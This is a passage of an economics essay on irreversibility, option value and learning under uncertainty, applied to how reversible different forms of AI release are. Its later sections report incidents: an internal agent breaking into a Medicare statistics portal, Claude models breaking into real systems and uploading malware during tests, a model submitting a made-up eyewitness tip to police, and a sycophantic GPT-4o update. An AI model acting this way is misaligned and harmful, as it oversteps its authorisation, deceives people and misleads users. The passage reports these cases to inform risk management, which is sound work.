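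Some American courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and usually halted projects that might cause it. But they made an exception where halting a project would do irreparable harm to the environment. For example, an order against using a logging road might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees, and the infection could spread through national forests. The Supreme Court rejected the general presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

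Sunstein thinks irreversibility should still count in two ways. The more familiar is option value, at least where the possible loss is serious and restoring what was lost would be impossible or very expensive. Where both choices risk such losses, the regulator has to compare how likely and how large they are. On climate change, he judged that the irreversible damage from warming justified the irreversible spending to reduce emissions.

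Sunstein also gives weight to the loss of irreplaceable things. People who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as a sum of money that someone could repay. A regulator should therefore consider what kind of thing would be lost as well as its price. The species is still not infinitely valuable, and he accepts that people trade such goods against others all the time.

Risks on both sides of a choice are not necessarily equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* objects to critics of precaution who treat every choice as a balance of similar dangers. For example, a country could avoid some offshore drilling by saving energy, which would carry no appreciable risk of catastrophe.

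Flexibility can also be undesirable. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A legislature might want an AI safety rule to be hard to repeal if it expects companies to lobby against it as soon as public attention moves on. Being hard to repeal is then part of the rule's value, though it would also protect a mistaken rule.

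### Comparing a delay, a law and a release

A company that delays its own release can end the delay at any time. A law is harder to undo, but legislators can make it lapse on a set date unless they vote to renew it, whereas nobody can set an effective expiry date for published weights.

In Pindyck's climate models, waiting did well because it committed society for only a short time, while adopting the policy was permanent. For AI, the same reasoning favours a temporary delay over publishing a model's weights, and holding off on a permanent law that would be hard to amend. It gives much less reason to object to a short pause with a fixed end, or to a hosted release that the developer can withdraw. The argument that restrictions are irreversible is therefore strongest against permanent restrictions, and it supports expiry dates and regular reviews more than it supports immediate release.

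Even a delay that ends on time permanently loses benefits that come from a continuing flow, whereas it only postpones those that come from a fixed stock. Oil left in the ground is still there five years later, so at a discount rate of 4%, a five-year delay reduces its present value by about 18% if the price stays the same. A medical treatment provides a flow of benefits. If it would save 200 lives a year, a six-month delay results in about 100 deaths that its later success cannot reverse.

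The losses from restricting nuclear power are a common example of this second kind. Winter and Bullock think that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented. If they are right, most of those deaths resulted from how long the restrictions lasted. An initial delay of six months would have caused only a small share of them.

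Suppose an AI model for hospitals would save those 200 lives a year, and six months of tests have a 5% chance of finding a fault that the company could then fix at once. During the delay, 100 people die whom the model would have saved. The tests save more lives than that on average only if the fault would otherwise kill more than 2,000 people. If the company hosts the model and could withdraw it in time to prevent nine tenths of the deaths, the fault would have to be capable of killing more than 20,000 people without a withdrawal. If the tests find no fault, but the law that required them keeps the model out of hospitals for ten more years, another 2,000 people die.

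There are deaths on both sides of this calculation, so the irreversibility of death does not help to choose between them. The calculation also assumes that the company's delay prevents the harm, which may not be true if a rival is about to release a model with the same fault. Waiting may also harm different people from those it protects. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mainly on those least able to bear it. With the hospital model, much of that burden would fall on patients who have no other treatment.

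## When expected learning does and does not justify more caution today

The 1974 result is about a planner who develops all of a tract now or none of it. Many decisions are instead about how much to do. A country chooses how many tons of carbon dioxide to emit, and a company with a new AI model chooses how many customers may use it this month. Economists have found that expecting to know more next year justifies doing less this year in some models of these decisions, but not in others.

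In the all-or-nothing case, news is worthless to a planner who has already developed the land, so the prospect of news can only strengthen the case for waiting. If she can develop any fraction of the land, that conclusion no longer follows. A planner who has developed a third of the tract can still use the news on the rest, and so can one who has developed half. News makes both plans more valuable, and it gives the planner a reason to develop less today only if it adds more value to the plan with less development.

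### What it means to expect better information

Studying how the prospect of learning more affects today's choice requires a definition of "more". Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, used one from the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is more informative than another if anyone would do at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever they have to decide and whatever they want.

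Suppose a government thinks a chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Study A gives the right answer 80% of the time, and study B 60% of the time. After study A the government will put the chance of harm at either 80% or 20%, and after study B at either 60% or 40%. Study A is more informative because anyone who has its result can imitate study B by randomly reversing that result one time in three. Economists call this garbling, and nobody could gain from doing it.

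Study A spreads the government's later beliefs further apart but does not make the risk smaller, because those beliefs average 50% in both cases. Epstein compared the effect of expecting better information with the effect of facing a smaller risk from the start and found no general relationship between them.

Many sources cannot be ranked this way. If one test shows whether an AI model can break into computer networks and another shows whether it can help someone make a weapon, neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because different users would prefer different tests.

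### Epstein's theorem

In Epstein's model, a decision maker chooses an amount x today, receives some news, makes a second choice, and then learns the true state of the world. As in Arrow and Fisher's model, the learning is independent of the first choice.

Let p be the probability she assigns to harm after the news. J(x, p) is the value of the whole plan if she chose x today, believes p after the news, and then makes the best second choice. Jₓ(x, p) is the marginal value of x, the rate at which J changes as x increases. At the best x, Jₓ averages zero over all the news she might receive, so the gains from a slightly larger x after some news balance the losses after other news.

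The theorem has three parts:

- If Jₓ is convex in p, better information raises the best x.
- If Jₓ is concave in p (its graph never bends upwards), better information lowers the best x.
- If Jₓ is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x and others lower it.

This again follows from Jensen's inequality. Better information spreads the possible values of p around the same average, which raises the average of Jₓ if Jₓ is convex. That average was zero at the old choice, so it is now positive, and she gains by choosing more x. If Jₓ is concave, the average becomes negative and she gains by choosing less.

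Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to the first choice, which can be convex or concave in p even though J is always convex in p. The condition is hard to check because one must first work out the best second choice for every belief.

### Farms and highways

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner divides a tract between farms and highways. She can pave farmland now or later, but cannot turn a highway back into a farm. Here x is the share of the land she leaves as farmland today, so a larger x is more cautious.

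Suppose she has left one more acre as farmland. If the news makes her want to pave that acre, it adds nothing to the value of her later choice. If the news makes her wish she had more farmland, the acre is worth the extra benefit of a farm over a highway. The later marginal value of x is therefore the larger of zero and an expected benefit. The expected benefit is linear in p, so the larger of the two is convex in p. Better information then leads her to keep more farmland.

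Suppose the ideal share of farmland is 40% in the first period and will be either 90% or 10% in the second, with equal odds. In each period, the planner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and ideal shares. If she will learn nothing before the second period, she should keep 45% of the land as farms today. If she will learn the second ideal share in time, she should keep about 57%, because she can pave more land if the ideal is 10% but cannot restore farmland if it is 90%.

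As before, the news matters only if it can change what she does. If the second ideal share were either 70% or 90%, she would keep 60% today with or without news, because she would pave nothing more in either case. Epstein pointed out that news affects her first choice only if it distinguishes a future in which she paves more from one in which she doesn't.

A producer faces a similar problem when it can order machines early at a low price, or later at a higher price when it knows more about demand. Epstein showed that better information makes the early order smaller.

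### When going back is possible at a cost

The planner in this example can pave land freely but cannot restore any. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) replaced this absolute limit with a cost that rises smoothly. They found that the effect of learning then depends on fine details of the costs and benefits, such as whether the cost of a change rises at an increasing or a decreasing rate.

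The farmland example shows why. Suppose that a late change increases the planner's losses by the square of the share of land she changes. The table gives the share of farmland she should keep today.

| What she can do in the second period | Share kept if no news will come | Share kept if she will learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pave freely, restore nothing | 45% | 57% |
| Pave freely, restore at a cost | 43% | 50% |
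| Pave or restore, at the same cost | 43% | 43% |
| Pave at a cost, restore freely | 40% | 34% |

The prospect of learning is a weaker reason to pave less today if paved land can be restored. If paving later costs as much as restoring, that reason disappears, even though every later change is costly. If only paving later is costly, the prospect of learning leads the decision-maker to pave more today.

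In this example, the case for caution depends on how the cost of scaling back compares with the cost of expanding late. A developer who can expand a service at any time but would struggle to cut it back has a reason to start small. That reason is weaker if expanding later would be difficult.

Salanié and Treich explain that, in problems without an absolute limit, better information favours first choices that make later mistakes more damaging, because a better-informed person expects to make fewer of them. For example, a sailor with a reliable weather forecast can go further from the harbour. This explanation runs against the usual emphasis on flexibility.

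### Saving for an uncertain return

Today's choice may also affect how well off people are later, as it does in Epstein's savings example. A consumer divides her wealth over three periods. Her first-period savings earn a known return, and her second-period savings earn an unknown one. She learns something about the unknown return before deciding how much to save in the second period.

Consumption is irreversible, since a person cannot save money she has already spent. If she expects to learn more about the return on her investments, she may have a reason to save more today, so that she has more to invest once she knows the return. But better information will also help her manage her later wealth, so she can expect to be better off in future, which is a reason to spend more today.

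Which effect is larger depends on her coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 2, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value she places on an extra unit of consumption by about 2%. Someone with a coefficient of 1 is indifferent between keeping her present consumption and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. She would accept that gamble if her coefficient were lower and refuse it if it were higher.

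Suppose she has 100 to spend over the three periods. Her savings keep their value until the second period, and whatever she saves then will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal odds. With a coefficient of 0.5, she saves about 72 in the first period if she expects no news, and about 74 if she expects to learn the return before choosing her second-period savings. With a coefficient of 2, she saves about 71 if she expects no news and about 70 if she expects to learn the return. With a coefficient of 1, she saves two thirds of her wealth in either case.

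These changes are small, but it is the more cautious consumer who keeps less in reserve because of the prospect of learning.

### When past use adds to later harm

Gollier and colleagues found a similar conflict in the case they thought most relevant to the precautionary principle, where early use of a product adds to later harm. In their model, society uses a free but possibly toxic good in two periods. The harm occurs in the second period and is proportional to that period's use plus whatever remains of the first period's use after decay. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the good is.

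A society that expects better science has two conflicting reasons to change what it does today. It will later use the good more efficiently, taking more if it is safe and less if it is not. It can therefore expect to be richer, which is a reason to worry less about the future and use more now. But because its later use will depend on what it learns, its later welfare is also harder to predict today, which is a reason to use less now.

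Risk aversion determines the strength of the first effect and prudence the strength of the second. A risk-averse person values each extra unit of consumption less than the one before. A prudent person saves more when her future income becomes riskier. To define both exactly, let v be the utility, or value to society, of second-period consumption, and let v′, v″ and v‴ be its first three derivatives. Then

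absolute risk aversion: A = −v″/v′

absolute prudence: P = −v‴/v″.

Better information reduces today's use if P is at least 2A, that is, if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

The factor of two comes from a short calculation for small risks. Let z be the unknown net benefit of using one unit, after subtracting its harm. Once the news is in, the best total amount to use is about E[z]/(A × E[z²]). If m stands for E[z]²/E[z²], this adds about m/A to average consumption and gives consumption a variance of about m/A². The rise in the average lowers the expected value of an extra unit of later consumption by a proportion A × m/A, which is m. The variance raises it by a proportion ½ × P × A × m/A², which is mP/2A. The net change is

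m × (P/2A − 1).

Better information makes m larger on average. So if P is greater than 2A, an extra unit of later consumption becomes more valuable, and society should use less of the good today. If P is less than 2A, society should use more today.

If relative risk aversion is constant with coefficient γ, then at consumption c, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c. Prudence is at least twice risk aversion only if γ + 1 is at least 2γ, so γ can be at most 1. Although people usually associate the precautionary principle with caution, under this condition expecting better science justifies more precaution only in a society willing to accept an even chance of doubling or halving its consumption.

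It is not clear whether real societies meet this condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of the coefficient from 0.1 to 100. A value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds, and at that value better science would be a reason to use more now. Many climate models assume a coefficient of exactly 1, at which the two effects cancel. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why studies using those models found that learning made little difference to the best policy.

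Gollier and colleagues proved the condition only for small risks, for harms with two possible levels, and for a family of utility functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. For any utility function outside that family, they could construct one case where better information reduces early use and another where it increases early use.

### Adding irreversibility

So far, society in this model could undo its early use by removing the toxic substance later. Gollier and colleagues then assumed that society cannot reduce the stock faster than it decays. This adds the irreversibility effect, because bad news might make society want to remove more than it can. If prudence is at least twice risk aversion, this limit strengthens the case for using less today, at least in the cases for which they had proved that condition.

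They simulated an example in which each unit does harm of either 0.8 or 1.15, compared with a benefit of 1. The two levels of harm are equally likely at first, and the best information they considered moves the odds only to 70–30 one way or the other. With square-root utility, which has a coefficient of 0.5, they report that first-period use falls from 10 with no information to 4 with the best information. It falls to less than 2 if society cannot reduce the stock.

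With a coefficient of 1, information had no effect on early use until it was good enough that bad news would make society want to remove some of the stock. Beyond that point, early use fell. With a coefficient of 2, the two effects conflicted. Better information increased early use when society could reduce the stock. If society could not reduce it, a small improvement in information slightly lowered early use at one level of information but raised early use at a higher level of information.

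These examples depend on particular numbers, but they show that irreversibility and the prospect of learning may not be enough to determine whether today's policy should be more cautious. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concluded that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because of other effects like these.

### A warming model that goes the other way

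The result can fail even without risk aversion. Several economists had argued that the irreversibility effect justified larger cuts in greenhouse gases if climate science was likely to improve. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, replied that even the simplest model of warming does not meet Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot show whether the effect applies.

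Salanié and Treich's version of the Ulphs' model makes the reason easier to see. Suppose that a country emits a gas in two periods. It would emit 100 in each period if the gas were harmless, and its loss from emitting less is half the square of the shortfall. The gas is equally likely to be harmless or to do damage equal to half the square of total emissions.

If the country will not learn whether the gas is harmful, it should emit 50 in each period. If it will find out before the second period, it should emit 60 in the first. It can then raise emissions to 100 if the gas is harmless or cut them to 20 if it is not. Expecting to learn makes today's emissions less dangerous, because the country will cut back later if the gas proves harmful.

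The country's inability to take gas out of the air makes no difference here, because even after bad news it still wants to emit 20. Gollier and colleagues likewise thought that real societies were rather unlikely to want negative emissions.

If the damage in the harmful case were eight times as large, the limit would matter. The country should emit about 11 in the first period if it will learn nothing and 20 if it will learn. If it will learn and could also remove gas later, on the same cost formula, it should emit about 38. Irreversibility therefore lowers today's emissions from 38 to 20, but this is still more than the 11 it should emit without learning.

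The country still emits only a fifth of what it would emit if the gas were harmless, because the expected damage is large. The theorems in this section compare people who face the same risk and differ only in how much they expect to learn. The case for caution can therefore remain strong even where the prospect of learning slightly weakens it.

In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also adapted an existing empirical model of warming. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information about damage made the best current emissions cuts smaller.

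Other climate models of the 1990s produced different results. Ha-Duong noted that in Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg's model, the best level of emissions over the next 20 to 40 years was roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved. In his own model, a government chose between cutting emissions early and following the usual path for two decades, then set a ceiling on carbon dioxide once it knew more. In most cases the irreversibility of emissions mattered more than the irreversibility of spending to prevent them, and the option value was about half the cost of acting early. This range suggests that the results depend on how each model represents damage, costs and later choices.

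### How widely does the effect hold?

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) thought economists had become too pessimistic about whether the effect holds. They argued that several of the conditions in earlier papers were sufficient for the effect but not necessary.

One of these conditions came from Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who showed in 1984 that the effect holds if a planner's total benefit, as a function of her first choice, has a single peak (strict quasi-concavity). They also gave an example with a wave-shaped benefit function, in which both the condition and the effect fail. Narain and colleagues changed one part of the curve, and the effect returned even though the benefit still failed the condition. They also doubted that such functions described many real economic problems.

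They made the same criticism of Gollier and colleagues. They argued that if prudence is less than twice risk aversion, the effect is no longer guaranteed but may still appear. In the simulation with a coefficient of 2, for example, better information lowered early use over part of the range.

Their other main argument was about what counts as flexible. Epstein had studied a firm that buys capital, such as machines, before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers after learning more. Better information could lead the firm to buy either more or less capital, so the effect seemed to fail. Narain and colleagues replied that the more flexible choice is sometimes more capital and sometimes less. A firm with few machines can still produce a wide range of output if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise it needs many machines to keep that range. They showed that, with a standard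 production function, better information moves the firm towards the more flexible amount in both cases.

This preserves the principle that learning favours flexibility, but makes it less useful as advice. Buying less is not always more cautious, so a manager would have to know how easily workers can replace machines before she could tell which purchase was the cautious one.

Narain and colleagues accepted that the effect fails in Epstein's savings example when the coefficient is above 1, but they disagreed about the cause. In the usual formula, one number sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Using simulations with a formula that separates the two, they traced the failure to the dislike of uneven consumption. They argued that the effect still holds where a planner simply adds up benefits over time. The published version, *The irreversibility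 effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007), kept both the broader claim and this exception.

The warming example is hard to reconcile with this defence. The country adds up its benefits and losses over time, its total has a single peak, and lower emissions today clearly leave it more choices. It still emits more today when it expects to learn. The effect may hold more widely than Epstein's conditions suggest, but exceptions can arise without strange functions or an unusual dislike of uneven consumption.

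An intermediate version of the paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, gives perhaps the most helpful condition, which is that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. This is always true in the all-or-nothing case. It fails in the warming example, where information is worth more to a country that has already emitted a lot, because that country has more to lose by failing to cut back when the gas is harmful.

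### A yes-or-no release and a gradual scale-up

Publishing an AI model's weights is close to the all-or-nothing case. If the company expects independent information before its next decision, this can only strengthen the case for waiting, whatever society's degree of prudence. The benefits of publishing now may still outweigh the case for waiting.

Suppose a company that hosts a model can admit a thousand users or a million. Whether the prospect of learning more should affect that choice depends on the lasting effects of today's use. If the company can freely change the number next month, and this month's use does not affect next month's benefits or harms, then learning that would happen regardless of how many users it admits gives it no reason to admit more or fewer now.

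Suppose instead that customers come to rely on the model, so that the company can easily add users but can hardly remove them. The scale-up then resembles the choice between farms and highways, and the prospect of learning favours a smaller start. This reason for starting small is weaker if expanding later would also be costly, for example because the company must reserve computing power in advance.

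Some harms may instead build up with total use. Pupils might lose a little more writing practice with each month they rely on an AI tutor, and the damage might grow faster as the months add up. A school system in this position is more like the country in the warming example. If it expects good evidence next year and could then restrict the tutor sharply, it might reasonably allow more use this year than if it expected to learn nothing.

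A partial test is to ask what the company or school would do after the worst plausible news. If it would only slow down, its inability to undo past use gives no reason for a smaller start. If it would want to undo some past use, irreversibility favours a smaller start, though the other effects of learning may outweigh this. A regulator who wants a lower cap on users because more evidence is coming should therefore be able to say which part of the early use she might later wish to undo.

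## How reversible different kinds of AI release are

How much of an early release a developer can undo depends largely on its form. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places forms of access on a scale from internal use to weights that anyone can download. The most important boundary is the point where the weights become public. Before then, a developer can update safety filters, close accounts, monitor use, or shut the model down, but afterward it can do none of this to copies that other people hold.

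The table compares five forms of release. The times are rough and are measured from when the developer decides to act, which may be long after the harm began.

| Form of release | What the developer can withdraw | How fast | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The whole model | Minutes | Lost staff time and research | Anything the model did to outside systems |
| Trusted testers, through the developer's servers | All access | Minutes to hours | Lost test results | Saved outputs and what the testers learned |
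| Hosted model | All access, or just the latest update | Hours to about a day | Lost revenue and lost use | Saved outputs, harm done, users' habits, models trained on the outputs |
| Hosted model that others have built on | The same | Hours, or months if customers get time to adapt | Broken products and the work of adapting another model | The same, plus customers' dependence |
| Open weights | Official downloads and the developer's own hosted version | Hours, with no effect on copies | Small for the developer | Every copy and every modified version |

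### Internal use and trusted testers

A company can stop an internal model at once without disappointing customers, but it may be unable to undo what the model has already done. An AI agent can act on other people's computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending in June 2026 without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Stopping the agent could not undo the break-in, and the weakness it used was still there when government staff checked in September.

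Trusted testers usually use a model through the developer's servers, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. The developer can close their accounts quickly and, because it knows who they are, ask them to delete what they saved.

A developer has much less control if it sends testers the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled downloads for approved users among the ways to avoid the full risk of an open release. The Llama case suggests that developers should treat such downloads as nearly irreversible.

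### A hosted model

The best-documented withdrawal of a hosted release is OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

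This update was easy to reverse. OpenAI controlled every copy and had an earlier version ready to restore, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the update in only a few days.

Withdrawing a model does not erase the outputs people have saved, and other developers can train their own models on those outputs. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 to collect 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's hosted models and used them to train a model called Alpaca. OpenAI shut down the original model in January 2024, but the researchers had published the examples, so anyone can still train on them. A model trained this way usually acquires only some of the original's abilities.

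### A hosted model that others have built on

Many businesses build hosted models into their own products. Notion, which makes note-taking software, built a feature on Anthropic's models. A developer can still switch off such a model within a day, but doing so would break the products built on it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, explain why those companies cannot simply switch to another model. As a business uses a model, its staff learn where it does well, where it fails, and how best to adapt it. If this knowledge is of little use with a rival's model, the business must redo much of this work when it switches.

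Xu and colleagues study this in a two-period model in which a rival arrives in the second period. If customers learn a lot from use, the first developer does best to charge a low fee at the start. The low fee encourages heavy use, which gives customers too much experience with the developer's AI model to want to switch when the rival arrives. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to make its AI model hard to replace, which also makes it costly to withdraw. The effect weakens if customers can reuse their experience with another AI model.

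A hosted release can become less reversible as customers come to depend on it. A developer that could easily have withdrawn a model in its first week may have thousands of customers relying on it a year later, so an estimate of reversibility made at release will go out of date.

### Open weights

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", because nobody can close an open model again. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the point does not come only from critics of openness. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, similarly write that open-weight models have "no undo button".

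A developer that regrets an open release can remove the official download, ask other websites to remove their copies, and publish a corrected version. But Tse and colleagues point out that a correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues note that developers can often do little to enforce it.

These measures may still do some good. The largest models need expensive computers, so many people use copies that cloud companies host, and those companies could stop hosting a model with a serious fault. That would stop much of the careless use but do little about well-funded groups with their own copies. Tse and colleagues expect the added risk from the largest open models to be concentrated among such groups.

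Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after its weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw it, and everyone else has to respond, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks. They therefore want developers to apply stricter danger thresholds to open-weight models than to hosted ones.

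Users can benefit from this permanence. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model does not have to worry that the developer will change it or take it away.

Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. Zhang puts the lag at six months to a year, citing the research group Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported an older Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap can be much smaller in a particular field. Zhang notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge.

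The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives people some months to see what an ability does in hosted models before anyone can download a model that has it. It also limits what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model, since an open-weight model that can do the same things may appear within a year.

Developers can also approach an open release in stages. In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, an early language model, so it published the smallest version in February, then larger ones, and the full model in November. It could not recall any version it had published, but after each stage it could still hold back the next. By contrast, Z.AI could have reversed every step of its 2026 release of GLM-5.3 except the last, when it published the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI broadened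 hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Four things to measure

Two hosted models can differ greatly in how much harm their developers could undo. A developer can compare releases more precisely by estimating four quantities:

- Time to detection is the time between the start of a harm and the moment when the developer notices it.
- Harm done before withdrawal is the damage up to the moment when the developer has withdrawn the model.
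- The share of further harm that withdrawal stops is the part of the later damage that would not happen after a withdrawal.
- The cost of withdrawal includes losses to the developer, its customers and their users.

Suppose a fault in a hosted model would do one unit of harm a day for two years, or 730 units in total. The developer withdraws the model after 73 days, when the fault has done 73 units of harm. Criminals have saved enough of the model's output to keep doing harm at a fifth of the previous rate, so withdrawal prevents 80% of the remaining 657 units. That is about 526 units, or 72% of the total. Faster detection would have helped only a little, since withdrawal after five days would have prevented 79%.

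Speed matters more if the harm comes early. If half of the harm fell in the first month, for example because criminals rushed to use a new ability before their victims could prepare, withdrawal after 73 days would prevent less than 40% of it. With open weights, withdrawal might stop only 10% of the remaining harm, so the developer could prevent at most 10% of the total, however quickly it noticed the problem.

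### Time to detection

OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within three days. Other recent cases took much longer.

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One was a Philadelphia police page asking the public for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account. Anthropic found the account in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

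*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search for signs that Claude had broken into real systems missed an incident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

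| Incident | Start | Until the developer knew | Until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | About a week |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | At most 54 days | 83 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 72 days | 81 days |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | About 7 months | At most about 8 months |

Anyone who used ChatGPT could see the flattery. In the other cases, someone had to search the records of past runs, and the people affected were little help. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three companies in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the break-ins.

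Slow reporting can add to the delay. OpenAI's staff had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, but they did not write to the agency until 10 September. For those 29 days, the agency that could repair the portal did not know about its weakness. According to Information Age, the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, staff saw it the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

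The times in the table probably make detection look faster than it is, because they omit incidents that nobody has found yet. The companies also had full logs of what their models had done. A developer has no such logs for other people's copies of an open-weight model, so it may never learn of a harm unless a victim or the police tell it. Gradual harms, such as pupils' loss of writing practice, are hard to detect under any form of release, because no single conversation shows them.

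### The share of further harm that withdrawal stops

When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT users stopped getting flattering replies from the newer one. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm when each new harm requires another reply from it.

Some harms continue after a model is withdrawn. During one of Anthropic's security tests, a Claude model uploaded malicious software to the internet. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that 15 systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. Withdrawing the model would not have deleted the software from the internet or from those systems.

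The Medicare agent had finished weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. OpenAI could prevent similar runs, but only the Australian agency could stop others from using the same weakness. In such cases, warning the victim promptly may prevent more harm than withdrawing the model.

This share is hard to measure because people who lose access to a model may carry on with saved outputs or another company's model, where the developer cannot see them. A developer could learn something by closing a group of abusive accounts and checking whether the same frauds continue elsewhere, but it would need help from banks, the police or other developers.

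### The cost of withdrawal

The rollback of April 2025 took OpenAI a few days of urgent work and caused some embarrassment. Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, although it said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

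The April update had been in use for a few days, whereas by August people had been talking to GPT-4o for over a year. In May, OpenAI had observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that sycophancy raises. A model that encourages such reliance may do more harm and be harder to withdraw, because the people it affects most are the ones who most want to keep it.

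A high cost also delays withdrawal, because the developer will want stronger evidence before it acts. In the earlier example, withdrawal after 73 days would prevent harm of 526 if the suspected fault was real. The developer should therefore withdraw once it thought the fault about 10% likely if withdrawal cost 50, but wait until it thought the fault 57% likely if withdrawal cost 300. The harm might continue while it gathered the extra evidence.

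Some of this disruption is avoidable. A business can keep a second model ready and test its product on both. A developer can keep an earlier version available to restore, as OpenAI did. But if a model can do something no earlier model could, customers who depend on that ability have no older version to return to.

### Harm done before withdrawal

The known incidents did little damage before the developers found them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the practical effects of this kind of behaviour so far as minimal. Luck played some part. Fortune reports that the police website had marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so a spam filter, rather than the company's ability to stop its model, kept a false lead out of a murder investigation.

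A minor fault can do a lot of harm in a few days if enough people use the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the company had 500 million users a week. If the April update had led one in a million of them into a serious mistake, about 500 people would have suffered before the rollback.

Releasing a model to fewer people at first reduces this harm if the developer will find the fault by a certain date, for example because it reviews its logs every month. A release to 1% of users would then do about 1% as much harm before the review as a full release. But if the developer notices a fault only after about 100 people have complained, a small release will take much longer to produce those complaints and will do roughly as much harm by then as a full release.

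The developer must also be checking for the right problem. OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to those checks.

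Starting with a small release gives little protection against a single user who can do enormous damage in one act, even if the developer can withdraw the model within minutes.

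## How the degree of reversibility changes the assurance needed before release

Suppose the company with the finished AI model has run its first tests and now sees a 5% chance that the model is seriously harmful. Whether that chance is low enough for release depends partly on what the company could still do if the model did prove harmful. The calculation below considers both. All its numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

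### A limit on the chance of harm

The company can release the AI model now, or wait one period and learn for certain whether it is harmful. Everyone's gains and losses count, including those of people outside the company.

- b is the gain from releasing one period earlier.
- p is the probability that the AI model is harmful.
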